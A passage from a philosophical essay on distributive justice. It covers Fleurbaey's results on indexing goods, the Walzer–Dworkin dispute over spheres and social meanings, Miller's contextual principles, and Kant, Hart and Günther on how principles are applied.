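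At least one axiom must be given up. An index without the Pareto axioms can ignore preferences, as the government did when it counted £1,000 and one hour equally. An index without Ordinal Non-Comparability can compare utility numbers directly, which makes it a measure of welfare. Fleurbaey prefers to give up Independence. He agrees with Arneson that anyone who keeps it faces the dilemma, but he doubts that there is a good reason to keep it. Suppose everyone has a claim to an equal share of society's resources. If a woman would prefer an equal share to what she has, and a man prefers what he has to an equal share, she has arguably done worse than he has. This judgment depends on how each of them ranks the equal share, which neither holds, and Independence excludes that information.

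### More of everything

It might seem that legislators could avoid all this in easy cases. Rawls assumes that if one person has more of every good than another, she is better off, whatever the weights. Economists call this principle dominance. Amartya Sen also relies on it, and says that such a case is "decidable without waiting to get agreement on the relative weights". But dominance conflicts with Weak Pareto, as four comparisons show:

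1. Anna with (2,6) is better off than Ben with (1,5), because she has more of both goods.
2. Ben with (1,5) is better off than Ben with (6,2), because he prefers it, by 21 to 14.
3. Ben with (6,2) is better off than Anna with (5,1), because he has more of both goods.
4. Anna with (5,1) is better off than Anna with (2,6), because she prefers it, by 21 to 14.

The fourth comparison leads back to the start of the first, so the ranking is circular. Changing the numbers would not help much. Fleurbaey proves that dominance and Weak Pareto can hold together over a range of bundles only if everyone ranks them all in the same order, so even a little disagreement about the value of free time is enough to cause the problem.

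In *Liberal Resourcism* (2013), the economist Bertil Tungodden and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne conclude that dominance must be rejected. They show that the conflict remains even if having more of everything only guarantees that a person is at least as well off. They imagine one person who has 100 oranges and one apple but cares almost entirely about apples, and another who has 99 oranges and no apples but cares almost entirely about oranges. They think it implausible to call the first person better off, since she has very little of what she wants and he has a great deal. On their view, the usual versions of Rawls's and Sen's theories fail because they accept dominance.

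Dominance has more in its favor than this example suggests. The man with 99 oranges would swap bundles, because he would gain an orange and an apple, but the woman would refuse. Likewise, Ben with (1,5) would rather have Anna's (2,6), and she would not want his bundle. It is hard to tell Ben that he is already better off than Anna. But to keep dominance, legislators would sometimes have to say that a person is no better off when he gets a bundle he prefers, which is at least as hard to defend.

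Fleurbaey shows that the same circle arises when dominance applies to sets of options instead of bundles. Someone might argue that legislators should compare sets because goods such as income matter for the choices they give people, and perhaps two people with the same options are equally well off, whatever they want. Fleurbaey accepts that a badly composed set may do less harm than a badly composed bundle, since the person still has some choice, but he thinks it would be better still to let her preferences influence what the options are.

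### The egalitarian-equivalent index

Fleurbaey's example of a consistent index is the egalitarian-equivalent index, which he adapts from work by Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler in the 1970s. It starts from a fixed reference bundle, x₀. For each person, it finds the multiple of the reference bundle that she would like exactly as much as what she has. This multiple is the number λ for which

u(a) = u(λx₀),

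and the person with the higher λ is better off.

Suppose Anna has the bundle (2,6), Ben has (1,5), and the reference bundle is (1,1). Anna gets a utility of 14 from her own bundle and 5λ from λ units of the reference bundle, so the two are equal when λ is 14/5, or 2.8. Ben gets 21 from his own bundle and also 5λ from the reference bundle, so his λ is 21/5, or 4.2. By this measure Ben is better off, although he has less of both goods. If the reference bundle is (1,4) instead, Anna's λ is 14/8, or 1.75, and Ben's is 21/17, or about 1.24, so Ben is worse off.

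| Reference bundle | Anna with (2,6) | Ben with (1,5) | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 2.8 | 4.2 | Anna |
| (1,2) | 2.33 | 2.33 | Neither |
| (1,4) | 1.75 | 1.24 | Ben |

The result changes because the bundle (1,4) contains a lot of free time, which Ben values highly. A small multiple of that bundle is enough to match what he has, so his score is low.

Whatever the reference bundle, the index gives each situation one number, so its rankings cannot be circular. It also respects each person's preferences and does not depend on the size of anyone's utility numbers. Dominance holds only among multiples of the reference bundle. If the reference is (1,1), for example, anyone with (3,3) counts as better off than anyone with (2,2). Fleurbaey proves that, under some technical conditions, any index that respects preferences and satisfies even this limited form of dominance must violate Independence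 and ignore the size of utility numbers. Roemer was therefore right that an index can follow people's preferences without measuring their welfare. But whoever chooses the reference bundle may decide whether Anna or Ben counts as worse off, and so whom the difference principle favours.

One natural choice is the average bundle, an equal share of everything there is to distribute. The moral argument for it is that everyone starts with an equal claim, which many people believe. Oddly, though, if the average bundle changes from the proportions of (1,1) to those of (1,4) because other people start working less, Ben goes from being better off than Anna to being worse off, even though their bundles and preferences haven't changed. People who think fair shares depend on what there is to share may accept this, but those who think how well off Ben is depends only on his own life will not.

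Tungodden and Vallentyne try to compare people without choosing a reference bundle. They suggest that an index should be neutral between different conceptions of a good life. Anna's preferences mirror Ben's, with money and free time swapped, so a neutral index should treat Anna with (2,6) as exactly as well off as Ben with (6,2). Ben prefers (1,5) to (6,2), so the index should rank Ben with (1,5) above Anna with (2,6). This ranking matches the one from the index that uses (1,1), but not the one from the index that uses (1,4).

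Neutrality therefore settles who is worse off in this case, but in few others. Suppose Carla wants money and free time only in a fixed proportion, as people want left and right shoes. Her preferences do not match Anna's or Ben's, even if the two goods are swapped, so the neutral index cannot compare her with either of them. Tungodden and Vallentyne call their theory radically incomplete for this reason. A reference bundle would fill the gaps, but they object that it would need a justification and that any single bundle would violate neutrality for most groups of people.

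Sometimes the reference is easier to justify. *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalent approach* (Fleurbaey 2008) discusses a practical version of the method, which adjusts a person's income by what she would pay for other things that matter to her. Suppose Arrow's haemophiliac earns $14,000 a year and would give up $4,000 of it to be healthy. His equivalent income is $10,000, so he is as well off as a healthy person who earns that much and has the same preferences. Good health is a plausible reference because nearly everyone wants it. No comparable standard exists for how many free hours a person should have.

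Later work has kept the general approach of treating well-being as a function of a person's bundle and her preferences, as in Adler and Decancq's (2021) survey of the field, *Well-Being Measurement*. Many measures fit that framework, so a legislature that adopted it would still have to choose one.

### Rawls's reply

Rawls did not expect a formula to decide how different goods weigh against one another. In his 1982 essay *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, which Fleurbaey quotes, he concedes that an index of primary goods may look to an economist like "ad hoc patchwork". He says the economist is partly right, because the index is not meant to be an accurate measure of something in people's minds, and he calls constructing it "a moral and practical problem".

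In the same essay Rawls rejects a proposal by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm to compare people by preferences that everyone shares at the deepest level. Kolm thought people would agree if they ranked personal characteristics together with external goods. Rawls answers that citizens in a free society have conceptions of the good that are opposed and even incommensurable, with no common scale for comparing them.

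Arneson thinks this answer undermines Rawls's own theory. If we cannot compare how well different lives go, we have no basis for saying that a sick, destitute and illiterate person is likely to lead a worse life than a healthy, wealthy and well-educated one. It would then be unclear why the second should give anything to the first. Rawls can reply that his index measures what people need as free and equal citizens, and that the destitute person lacks this whatever she thinks a good life is. This explains why she has a claim, but it does not show how legislators should weigh £1,000 a month against an extra free hour a day, since people can be free and equal citizens with more of either.

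Fleurbaey's results support Rawls's view that the problem is a moral one. Consistency and respect for preferences do not determine the reference bundle, so any argument for a particular bundle has to appeal to something else, such as a claim to an equal share. But the theorems do not prove that weighting requires contextual judgement. The people in the original position could adopt a rule in advance, such as "use the average bundle". Legislators would then need to know only what there is to share and what people prefer, and Tungodden and Vallentyne think preferences can be inferred, though not infallibly, from what people buy. A theory with such a rule could settle its own weights, but Rawls's theory has none and leaves the weights to legislators, who can adjust his index to their own society.

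### Sen's reply

Sen thinks legislators can manage without a complete index. Under his "intersection approach", they consider all the reasonable ways to weight the goods and accept only the rankings that every weighting produces. If different weightings rank two people differently, the legislators leave them unranked. He believes this partial agreement "can indeed take us quite a distance". According to Fleurbaey, Rawls was sympathetic. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls suggested that citizens need roughly the same kinds of primary goods whatever their plans of life, and he granted that without some such assumption the index problem is "known to be insoluble".

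Allowing the ranking to be incomplete does not fix the intersection approach. Every weighting that counts both goods as good favours a person who has more of both, so the approach includes dominance and leads to the same circle. Brun and Tungodden (1998), in *The indexing impasse*, show that the approach is incompatible with the Pareto principle unless everyone has identical preferences.

We can keep part of Sen's idea by looking for agreement among reference bundles instead of weights. Legislators could say that one person is better off than another only if she scores higher on the egalitarian-equivalent index for every reference bundle. Each version of the index is consistent and respects preferences, so the rankings they all share are consistent and respect preferences too. By this test, Anna with (2,6) and Ben with (1,5) are unranked, because the bundles (1,1) and (1,4) give opposite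 results. But suppose Anna has (10,1) and Ben has (1,2). If the reference bundle contains only money, she scores 10.25 and he scores 9. If it contains only free time, she scores 41 and he scores 2.25. She also scores higher with every mixture of the two, so she is better off, even though he has more free time.

This gives Sen's reply some force. A legislature can identify the worst-off group without ranking everyone, and if the poorest are far enough behind, the choice of reference bundle will not change which group that is. The choice matters most when people are similarly well off or have very different preferences, as Anna and Ben did at first. The legislature then still has to choose a reference bundle or leave the comparison open.

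Even a complete index might not end the argument about the queue in the town square. Suppose every recipient would rather queue and have the extra £20 than have neither. Any index that satisfies Weak Pareto will then count the policy as a gain for each of them. A citizen who finds the queue humiliating may answer that the recipients accept it only because they need the money, and that a government should not buy people's self-respect at any price. She objects to putting the two goods on one scale, as all these formulas do. Tungodden and Vallentyne defend doing so because a large enough gain in one good can plausibly make up for a small enough loss in another, but she would say that this depends on what the goods are.

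## Do goods carry their own principles of distribution?

The citizen who objects to the queue thinks some exchanges are wrong because of what the goods are. If she is right, people might find the principle for sharing a good by asking what it is for, and legislators would not always need a rate of exchange between self-respect and income. Philosophers have often tested this idea on medical care, the example the British philosopher Bernard Williams used in his 1962 essay *The Idea of Equality*.

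### Illness and haircuts

In his essay, which also appears in his collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), Williams sets preventive medicine aside and writes that "the proper ground of distribution of medical care is ill health". He calls this a necessary truth, since anyone who understands what medicine is already knows that sick people have a reason to receive it. In many societies, however, a sick person must also have money to get treatment. A rich person and a poor person with the same illness have the same need, and need is the ground for treatment, yet only the rich person gets treated. Williams calls this "an irrational state of affairs".

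Someone might object that nobody regards money as a reason for treatment, since illness gives a patient the right to treatment and money is only the means of securing that right. Williams accepts the distinction but thinks it makes his complaint clearer, because the reasons people accept for giving treatment do not determine who gets it. He compares this to a country where every citizen has the right to a fair trial but only rich and educated people can get one.

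Williams thinks merit is harder to settle than need. Suppose an expensive private school gives a better education than others. A critic says places should go to the most promising children. A defender answers that the school exists to maintain a tradition of leadership, and that the children of former pupils will do this best. They disagree about who should get places because they have different views of what good the school provides. Williams thinks such arguments have limits, since education can rationally serve only so many purposes, but he does not claim that only one answer falls within them.

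The American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by applying the argument to barbers. If doctors must treat patients by need because that is the purpose of medicine, barbers should apparently serve those who most need a haircut first. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2024), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains Nozick's reply by pointing out that a barber may cut hair because he likes talking to people or has to make a living. It is hard to see why he must put the purpose of haircutting before his own. Doctors have their own purposes too, and Nozick would object to a rule that stopped them from charging.

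Williams could answer that he is judging how a society arranges medical care, not telling a doctor whom to treat. A government could pay doctors their usual fees and charge patients nothing. Nozick responds that the argument then amounts only to the claim that a society should provide for its members' needs. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the definition of medicine. The purpose of haircutting is just as clear, and nobody infers from it that the state should provide free haircuts.

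The lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) give Williams a more careful premise, that people's reasons for distributing a good should reflect their reasons for providing it. This premise handles the barber example better. If a town opens a clinic to make sick people well, it would be odd for the town to auction the appointments. But the principle then depends on why the town opened the clinic. Where doctors provide treatment to earn a living, the same premise seems to allow them to charge for it.

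### Walzer's argument

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the American political theorist Michael Walzer bases a whole theory of justice on the community's reasons. His argument has four main steps. Most of the examples below come from the introduction to Reiner's *Walzer and Justice* (2025), a collection of essays on *Spheres of Justice*.

1. People create goods together and give them their meanings together. Bread may be the staff of life, the body of Christ, a symbol of the Sabbath or a way to welcome a guest.
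2. A list of basic goods that was valid everywhere would be too abstract to guide anyone in sharing them. Walzer has Rawls's primary goods in mind, but he thinks even food is a doubtful candidate. If people believed that the gods wanted bread burned, it would not be clear whether eating it or burning it came first.
3. The meaning of a good tells people how to share it. In the United States, according to Walzer, this means medical care by need, public honours by desert, offices by qualification and commodities by free exchange.
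4. Goods with different meanings therefore belong to separate "spheres", and injustice occurs when people use one good to capture another. Love is a good reason to marry someone and a bad reason to give him a government post.

The first two steps support the claim that people must interpret goods before they can share them justly. The third relies on the claim that interpretation alone is enough to give them the principle for sharing, which is easily confused with the earlier claim but does not follow from it. A traveller who learns that bread is a sign of hospitality in some country will understand why her host offers it to her, but she will not yet know what the country owes to people who have no bread.

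Walzer's approach deals with Nozick's barber example. Americans have spent public money on hospitals and medical research for decades, but not on haircuts. Walzer can therefore treat the two services differently without claiming that the purpose of every activity determines who should benefit from it.

### The town of Pullman

Walzer distinguishes between monopoly and dominance. People monopolise a good when they hold it against all rivals. A good is dominant when those who have it can use it to get many other goods. Many egalitarians want to break up monopolies, for instance by giving everyone the same amount of money. Walzer calls this "simple equality" and thinks it would soon collapse, because people would spend, save and trade their way back to inequality unless the state kept intervening. He would rather let some people have more money and limit what money can get them.

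One of Walzer's examples is George Pullman, who made railway carriages and built a town for his workers near Chicago in the 1880s. His company owned the houses, the shops and the church as well as the factory, and company officials ran the town. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, reviewing Walzer's book in The New York Review of Books in April 1983, sums up the complaint as being that Pullman tried to own his employees' lives as he owned their machines. In 1898 the Supreme Court of Illinois ordered the company to sell the property it did not need for manufacturing.

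Walzer thinks the injustice was that owning property let Pullman govern people, not that he was wealthy. If Pullman had sold half the company to a rival, he would have lost his monopoly, but the workers would still have been governed by their landlords. Walzer asks why ownership should give anyone the power to govern inside a factory if it does not do so in a town. Most Americans thought ownership did give that power in a factory, so he was using one accepted judgement to criticise another. A factory owner could answer that workers leave at the end of the day, whereas Pullman's tenants lived under his rules. To settle that argument, people have to decide which differences between a factory and a town matter, and they cannot infer this from the two accepted judgements.

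Walzer calls his ideal "complex equality", under which nobody's position with regard to one good lets others get ahead of him with regard to another. Knoll (2019), in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, quotes the example of two citizens competing for political office. The winner has more political power than the loser, but they remain equals in general as long as the office does not bring the winner better medical care, better schools for his children or business opportunities.

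Richard Arneson doubts that complex equality is equality at all. In *Against "Complex Equality"* (1990), he points out that the same people could rank highest in every sphere, each time for the right reason, and that the gap between top and bottom could be enormous in each. Clever, healthy and charming people might get the best education, the best jobs and the most desirable partners without using one good to obtain another. As Reiner explains, Walzer makes a "democratic wager" that talents such as memory, strength, artistic skill and compassion do not all go to the same people. Walzer admits that if they did, the result would be "an inegalitarian society". Arneson replies that such a society would be perfectly equal by the definition of complex equality, so Walzer must be relying on an ordinary idea of equality that he has not explained.

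In a 1995 response that Knoll quotes, Walzer said complex equality would make people "in fact more equal, on some measure", because some would have much less power to dominate others. Knoll takes the measure to be freedom from domination, while David Miller, a British political theorist, takes it to be equal status as citizens. Either reading gives the ideal some content, but Arneson had already argued that distributing goods according to their meanings might not achieve it. Under feudalism, the accepted meaning of honour allowed lords to dominate serfs. In the Chinese factories that Andrew Walder studied, Communist Party officials gave scarce consumer goods to politically loyal workers, and employees did not generally think this illegitimate. Keeping the spheres apart would not have freed the serfs or the factory workers, because the domination was part of how people understood the goods.

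*The Adjudicating Citizen* (1999) reaches a related conclusion by examining medical care and social security. It argues that Walzer's thesis about social meanings is too restrictive to explain complex equality, and proposes that citizens set the boundaries between spheres to achieve it. This is a sensible change to the theory, but a significant one, because citizens who move a boundary to protect their equality are using a principle that covers all the spheres and does not come from the meaning of any single good.

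### Dworkin's review

Dworkin attacked the third step of Walzer's theory. Walzer had cited public medical research, Medicare for the old and Medicaid for the poor as signs that Americans treat medical care as a need. Dworkin answered that Americans also let the middle classes buy far better care than the poor receive, and that this is equally part of their practice. Even people who agree that everyone should get some care disagree about whether it should include elective surgery or heart transplants. Dworkin concluded that Americans have no shared meaning for medical care, because they dispute what it means.

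Walzer wrote in his book that when people disagree about the meaning of a good, a just society must be "faithful to the disagreements" and provide ways to express them, ways to settle them and "alternative distributions". Dworkin found this mysterious. He asked whether it meant free care for the poor in some cities but not in others. Some questions need a single answer for the whole country, such as whether political action committees may finance election campaigns. And if justice consists in following shared understandings, people who have none cannot really be arguing about justice, only struggling for what they want.

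Yet Walzer argued that as long as the community pays for medical research, hospitals and doctors' fees, it must make the resulting services equally available to all citizens. Dworkin thought this tacitly assumed that there are a few fixed spheres and that a community must put each good wholly inside one of them. Without that assumption, a community could guarantee everyone some care and still let the rich buy more. Dworkin granted that a full national health service might be attractive, but said "we need an argument for it".

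### Walzer's letter

The New York Review of Books printed Walzer's answer that July. He denied that he had assumed fixed spheres, and wrote that some goods might have mixed principles and that their boundaries could change. He had considered two levels of care and rejected the idea because of what medicine means to Americans and because they had already chosen to pay collectively for some people's treatment. He described this argument as "historical, sociological, contingent". He would not say that every rich society that leaves medicine to the market is unjust, since a society might rightly spend its wealth on curing souls instead of bodies, or on defence, drama or education.

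He also distinguished two kinds of disagreement. People with a common tradition may interpret it differently. In the American argument over affirmative action, both sides accepted that jobs should have some connection with talent and performance, so their quarrel was evidence of a shared meaning. People from radically different cultures may not have even that in common and may have to negotiate a political compromise. Walzer had meant his suggestion of alternative distributions for them.

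This answers part of Dworkin's objection, since two judges can disagree about what a statute requires while still reading the same statute. But they need some way to tell whose reading is better, and so do Americans who disagree about medical care.

Walzer took his method from Dworkin's own theory of law. Dworkin had imagined Hercules, a judge of superhuman learning who decides hard cases by working out the principles that underlie a legal system's past decisions. Walzer wanted to study medical care in the same way, through the history, institutions and ideas of the people who provide it. He admitted that nobody short of Hercules would reach a final interpretation, but argued that people could still tell deep and inclusive accounts of their society from shallow and partisan ones.

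### Dworkin's reply

Dworkin replied in the same issue that the American record fits at least three interpretations. The first is that medicine belongs to the market, and Americans should abolish the free programmes as mistakes. The second is that medicine belongs to the sphere of need, and the privileges of the rich are the mistake. The third is that the tradition contains a more complex principle, that medicine belongs to the market with exactly the exceptions Americans have made, so nothing needs correcting.

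When several interpretations fit many of the past decisions, Hercules chooses the one he thinks comes closest to what abstract justice requires, not simply the one that fits the most decisions. Walzer cannot do this, because he holds that justice depends on what a society's conventions mean. He would have to use justice to interpret the conventions that are supposed to determine what justice requires.

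If Walzer could not appeal to Hercules, Dworkin's imagined ideal judge, Dworkin saw only two ways for him to reject the compromise between market and need. Walzer could call it unprincipled, but that would appeal to an idea of justice that did not come from convention. Or he could object that it follows neither the market nor need consistently, but that would assume the pure, fixed spheres he had just disowned.

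Walzer might look for a third way in the rest of American life. The country pays for schools and police for everyone, so one could argue that a medical system based on need would best fit its other institutions. But a defender of private medicine can reply that Americans leave most food and housing to the market. A wider search may rule out some interpretations, since it would be hard to find any American tradition that supports treating only the nobility. But it does not obviously favour need over the market, so the choice Dworkin described remains, with more evidence on both sides.

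Despite the tone of his review, Dworkin accepted the need for interpretation and denied only that it is enough. "Of course", he wrote, people cannot distribute goods until they understand what those goods mean to the men and women concerned. Nor did he expect concrete conclusions about American justice to apply to ancient Babylon. But he thought people also need principles for deciding which features of their society matter, and that they should accept those principles because they seem right, not because some convention already contains them.

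### How to choose an interpretation

In his 1986 review of *Spheres of Justice*, Joshua Cohen poses a dilemma about evidence. If an interpreter works out a community's values from its present practices, she cannot use them to criticise those practices. If she identifies the values in some other way, she needs to show that they are the community's. For example, an interpreter who looks at how Americans pay for medicine will probably find that they value a two-level system. If she says instead that they are committed to distributing medicine by need, she has to explain how she knows.

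The dilemma is less severe if practices conflict. Walzer could criticise how factories were governed by appealing to how Americans govern towns, and both were actual practices. But Cohen's point still matters when Walzer has to say which practice should change. Someone interpreting American institutions consistently could have concluded either that factories should be more democratic or that the court had been too hard on Pullman.

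Reiner defends Walzer by looking for agreement in people's underlying commitments rather than in their views on policy. On his reading, Walzer claims that most Americans are committed to health and long life, and that provision by need follows from that commitment. Walzer does not claim that most of them want free medical care. Earlier cultures had less hope of a long life and more faith in an afterlife. Few people today would choose, as Achilles did, to live gloriously and die young. Reiner says that critics must either deny that Americans have this commitment or show that it is compatible with buying and selling medical care.

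Critics can fairly easily show that the value of a long life explains why medical care matters so much without determining who should pay for it. People need food even more urgently than medicine, yet most countries let shops sell food while helping people who cannot afford it. A supporter of private medicine can also want everyone to live longer and believe that competition will produce better treatments. Even if she is wrong about the economics, she has not misunderstood what medicine means.

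The political theorist Georgia Warnke defends interpretation in another way in *Justice and Interpretation* (1992). She draws on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who studied how people understand texts. Readers of *Hamlet* test an interpretation by asking whether it makes sense of the parts and the whole together. Several interpretations can pass this test, and readers can learn from one another's without agreeing on one. Warnke thinks people can discuss the meaning of their social practices in a similar way. If she is right, Dworkin was wrong to assume that interpretation is useless unless one interpretation prevails, and Cohen was asking for a kind of proof that people don't expect of literary interpretations.

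But if we accept this defence, we can no longer claim that interpretation is enough. Two theatres can stage different interpretations of *Hamlet* in the same week, but a legislature has to decide whether public hospitals may charge their patients. If distribution by the market and distribution by need are both reasonable interpretations of the country's practice, the legislators must choose between them on some other ground.

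Walzer's sympathisers draw very different political conclusions from his approach. Reiner and his contributors use it to argue for a revival of social democracy. Gregory, in *The Moral Ontology of Walzerian Social Criticism*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, also defends the approach but rejects Walzer's egalitarianism. Gregory thinks the criteria that people in liberal democracies apply within each sphere support a good deal of social and political hierarchy, and he calls the result "philosophical conservatism". This disagreement supports the legal scholar Linda Mullenix's complaint, in *The Limits of Complex Equality* (1984), that Walzer had no clear method for resolving conflicts in a diverse society.

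### Does the theory make caste just?

Dworkin also accused Walzer of relativism. He argued that if a society is just when it follows its members' shared understandings, then a caste system is just in any society that traditionally accepts it. Walzer called Dworkin's account of his views on caste very partial and left the subject for another occasion, but he defended the general idea. He thought it odd to suppose that principles suitable for Americans must also suit ancient Babylonians, and he wanted principles that the people living under them could recognise and adopt.

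*Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics* (2018) credits Walzer with strengthening the case that other societies may have very different notions of justice without being unreasonable. If a practice is not unjust in another society, outsiders have no reason to interfere just because it would be unjust in their own. This is a useful warning to outsiders, but it does not show that a practice is just wherever people accept it.

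Dworkin argued that Walzer's relativism fails even as an interpretation of American life. Americans habitually ask whether their settled arrangements are fair, and Dworkin considered this practice more fundamental than any tradition about a particular good. He wrote that "justice is our critic not our mirror". The argument works well against anyone who says that Americans should simply follow their conventions, but it has less force in a society that has never had the habit of questioning its institutions, which is where the worry about caste is greatest.

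Williams raised a more general difficulty in 1962, before Walzer's book. He observed that people who suffer extreme exploitation often see themselves as their exploiters see them, or passively accept the role they are given. He also thought that stable hierarchies depend on people believing that the ranks are inevitable, and that people lose this belief once they realise the hierarchy itself produced it. Suppose a labourer agrees that his birth makes him unfit to draw water from the village well. His agreement helps make the well's meaning shared, but it is poor evidence that the village treats him justly.

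Reiner replies that meanings are always open to dispute and that critics can find egalitarian ideas in any tradition. This reply helps if the labourer or his neighbours object, because the village then has no settled understanding to follow. If nobody objects, the theory gives the labourer no ground for complaint, although he may be worse off than someone who is free to protest.

Gregory answers a similar charge from the philosopher Brian Barry, who said that Walzer reduces justice to a society's conventions. Gregory argues that every moral theory, including Barry's, must start either from a premise it treats as true or from conventions. Even if that is so, it does not make all starting points equally good. Starting from the equal worth of human beings gives someone a reason to oppose the rule about the well, which the village's shared understanding may not provide.

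The relativism objection therefore counts against the claim that interpretation is enough, but not against the need for it. A reformer who condemns caste everywhere still has to learn what drawing water or sharing a meal means in this village. Otherwise she might give the labourer a separate well without realising that this confirmed the insult.

### Miller's alternative

Miller thinks the right principle of distribution depends on how people are related to one another, rather than on what they are sharing. As Buckley describes the theory in *Justice in context* (2012), need is the right principle in a solidaristic association, such as a family, whose members have a common identity. Desert is the right principle in an instrumental association, such as a company, and equality is the right one in a political association, such as a state.

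Miller's theory explains why people can share one good in several ways without misunderstanding it. A nurse at home looks after whichever of her children is sicker. A company may offer its best employees a private health check as a reward. A state may give every citizen the same entitlement to hospital treatment. On this theory, Nozick's barber would also be acting properly if he cut his brother's hair for nothing before a job interview and charged the next customer full price.

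Miller expects that principles will generally not clash once people have properly specified the context. Buckley objects that people will argue about the context instead. Americans who see their country as a close community with a common identity will want medical care distributed according to need. Those who see public medicine as an insurance scheme may want benefits to reflect contributions, and those who think mainly of citizenship will want equal entitlements. These groups could agree about every law and hospital budget and still disagree about which relationship matters most. More facts would not necessarily help, because people would also have to decide how much weight to give them.

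Miller consults research on how people judge distributions to avoid inventing principles that nobody could live by. Buckley thinks this gives existing opinion too much authority. Before 1865, a study of white Southerners' beliefs would have suggested that they could never accept the abolition of slavery. But it would have been a mistake to conclude that a society without slaves was impossible, or that justice did not require one. People need some moral standard besides the beliefs themselves to know which beliefs a theory should respect and which it should try to change.

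Buckley also tries to rescue the theory by matching principles to how people's claims arise. People who jointly produce goods under common rules can claim what those rules entitle them to. People who had no part in producing the goods can claim them only because of something about themselves, such as need. This excludes some principles, but Buckley finds that it cannot settle conflicts between contexts when the case for a principle in one context depends on the case for a principle in another. For example, a worker may be entitled to her wages under fair economic rules while a sick stranger needs part of them for treatment, and how each claim arose does not show which should come first.

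Buckley's example of a kidney transplant suggests that facts about the good matter as well as the relationship between the patients. If a transplant will last only when the kidney matches the patient biologically, it makes little sense to give the kidney to whoever has waited longest, whether the patients are cousins, colleagues or fellow citizens. But several patients may match the same kidney, and the hospital cannot work out from their equal citizenship alone whether to draw lots or treat the sickest first.

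## Is applying a principle a separate stage from justifying it?

Rawls, Walzer and Miller all leave something for people to decide once they know the circumstances. Immanuel Kant gave a general argument that every theory must do so. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he distinguishes the understanding, which forms rules, from judgement, which recognises whether something falls under a rule. A second rule explaining how to use the first cannot replace judgement, because it is also general and people still have to recognise which cases fall under it. A third rule would leave them with the same problem. If every rule needed another rule for its use, nobody could use any. Since people do use rules, they must at some point recognise a case without a further rule.

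The doctors in the hospital began this regress when they defined the sickest patient as the one with the shortest expected survival. They could then define expected survival as the average survival of people at the same stage of the disease. Each rule removes one doubt, but a doctor still has to look at a scan and decide which stage the patient has reached.

Kant concluded that people can practise judgement but cannot learn it from instruction. He remarked that a physician, judge or politician may know many excellent rules, even well enough to teach them, and still apply them badly. Some lack natural judgement, and others have not had enough practice with examples and real cases.

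### Iron rings and toy cars

Aristotle had noticed a different problem, in which a case clearly falls under a rule but following the rule would be wrong. His example in the *Rhetoric* is a law against wounding people with iron. Lawmakers could not list every size and kind of iron weapon in a lifetime, so they have to use a general term. A man who hits someone while wearing an iron ring has therefore committed the offence by the letter of the law, but Aristotle thinks in truth he has not.

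Aristotle's remedy is equity, which he defines in the *Nicomachean Ethics* as a correction of the law where it fails because it is general. The judge should decide as the lawmaker would have done if he had been present. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. But a judge may not bend the law however he likes. To excuse the man with the ring, he needs some view of what the law was for.

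In *The Concept of Law*, Hart explains why lawmakers cannot prevent such problems by drafting more carefully. He says that general terms have an "open texture", with a settled core and an unsettled margin. If a rule bans vehicles from a park, it plainly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who made the rule could not foresee every combination of facts, so they had not fully settled their aims. They wanted a quiet park, but they were thinking of ordinary traffic and had not considered whether to give up some quiet so that children could enjoy toy cars. When such a car turns up, an official has to choose, and the choice makes the rule's aim more definite. In his own version of Kant's regress, Hart adds that rules for interpreting statutes cannot remove the uncertainty, because they too contain general terms that people have to interpret.

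Even the settled core of a rule's meaning may depend on the rule's purpose. Replying to Hart in 1958, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that Hart's rule against vehicles in the park forbids the memorial, so an unusual fact can make a clear case doubtful.

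A judgement that no rule dictates need not be arbitrary. A park keeper who turns away a bus has no further rule about buses, but he is plainly right, and a colleague who let the bus in would make a mistake that others could explain to him. Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly argues in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do. The regress also does not show that most cases are hard. Bus drivers stay out of the park without consulting anyone, whereas the disputes that reach court tend to be those that both sides think they might win.

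So Kant's argument supports O'Neill's claim that principles never determine their own applications, but the claim is weaker than it sounds, because people can use judgement and still agree, as two park keepers do when they turn away a bus. Whether Rawls's principles and the facts would lead all competent legislators to the same law depends on how many of their questions are like the one about the toy car, which the regress cannot establish.

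### The perfect norm

In *The Sense of Appropriateness*, first published in German in 1988, the German legal philosopher Klaus Günther treats application as a separate stage of reasoning with its own standard. He argues that most objections to moral and legal principles are really objections to how people apply them. He starts from Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is valid if everyone affected could accept the consequences of general compliance with it in a free and equal discussion. A norm here is any general rule about what people ought to do, which includes distributive principles.

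In the strong version of the test, as Moral Soriano explains in *¿Qué discurso para la moral?*, the participants must accept what the norm would do to everyone's interests in every particular situation. Günther (2000), in *Uma concepção normativa de coerência para uma teoria discursiva da argumentação jurídica*, a translation of a 1989 article, calls a norm that passed such a test "perfect". It could regulate its own application, because the participants would already have considered every situation in which it might harm anyone. But they would need unlimited knowledge and infinite time to do this. A theory of justice that settled everything in advance would require the same knowledge and time, unless its principles were so narrow that few situations fell under them.

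Under the weak version, participants consider only the consequences they can foresee, in circumstances that stay the same from one case to the next. Habermas had already limited the test to foreseeable consequences, and he later adopted Günther's separate stage of application, notably in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992).

Günther defends the weak version by looking at which norms people call valid. Everyone can foresee that "keep your promises" will sometimes conflict with "help people in an emergency", but nobody concludes that promises are not binding. People do reject the norm "you may break a promise whenever it benefits you". Acting on either norm would foreseeably harm someone. But acting on the selfish norm always harms those who relied on the promise, while keeping promises only sometimes conflicts with helping people. Those who need help can also want people to keep their promises.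 A test of validity therefore only has to examine what is the same in every case.

### A party and a sick friend

In Günther's main example, X promises to go to Smith's party, then learns that Jones, one of his best friends, is ill and needs his help. If X says that he made a promise and that people should keep their promises, Jones would ask why he mentions the promise and leaves out the illness. X could not answer by showing that his words to Smith amounted to a promise, or that the norm about promises is valid, since Jones disputes neither. He has to justify selecting some features of the situation and ignoring others.

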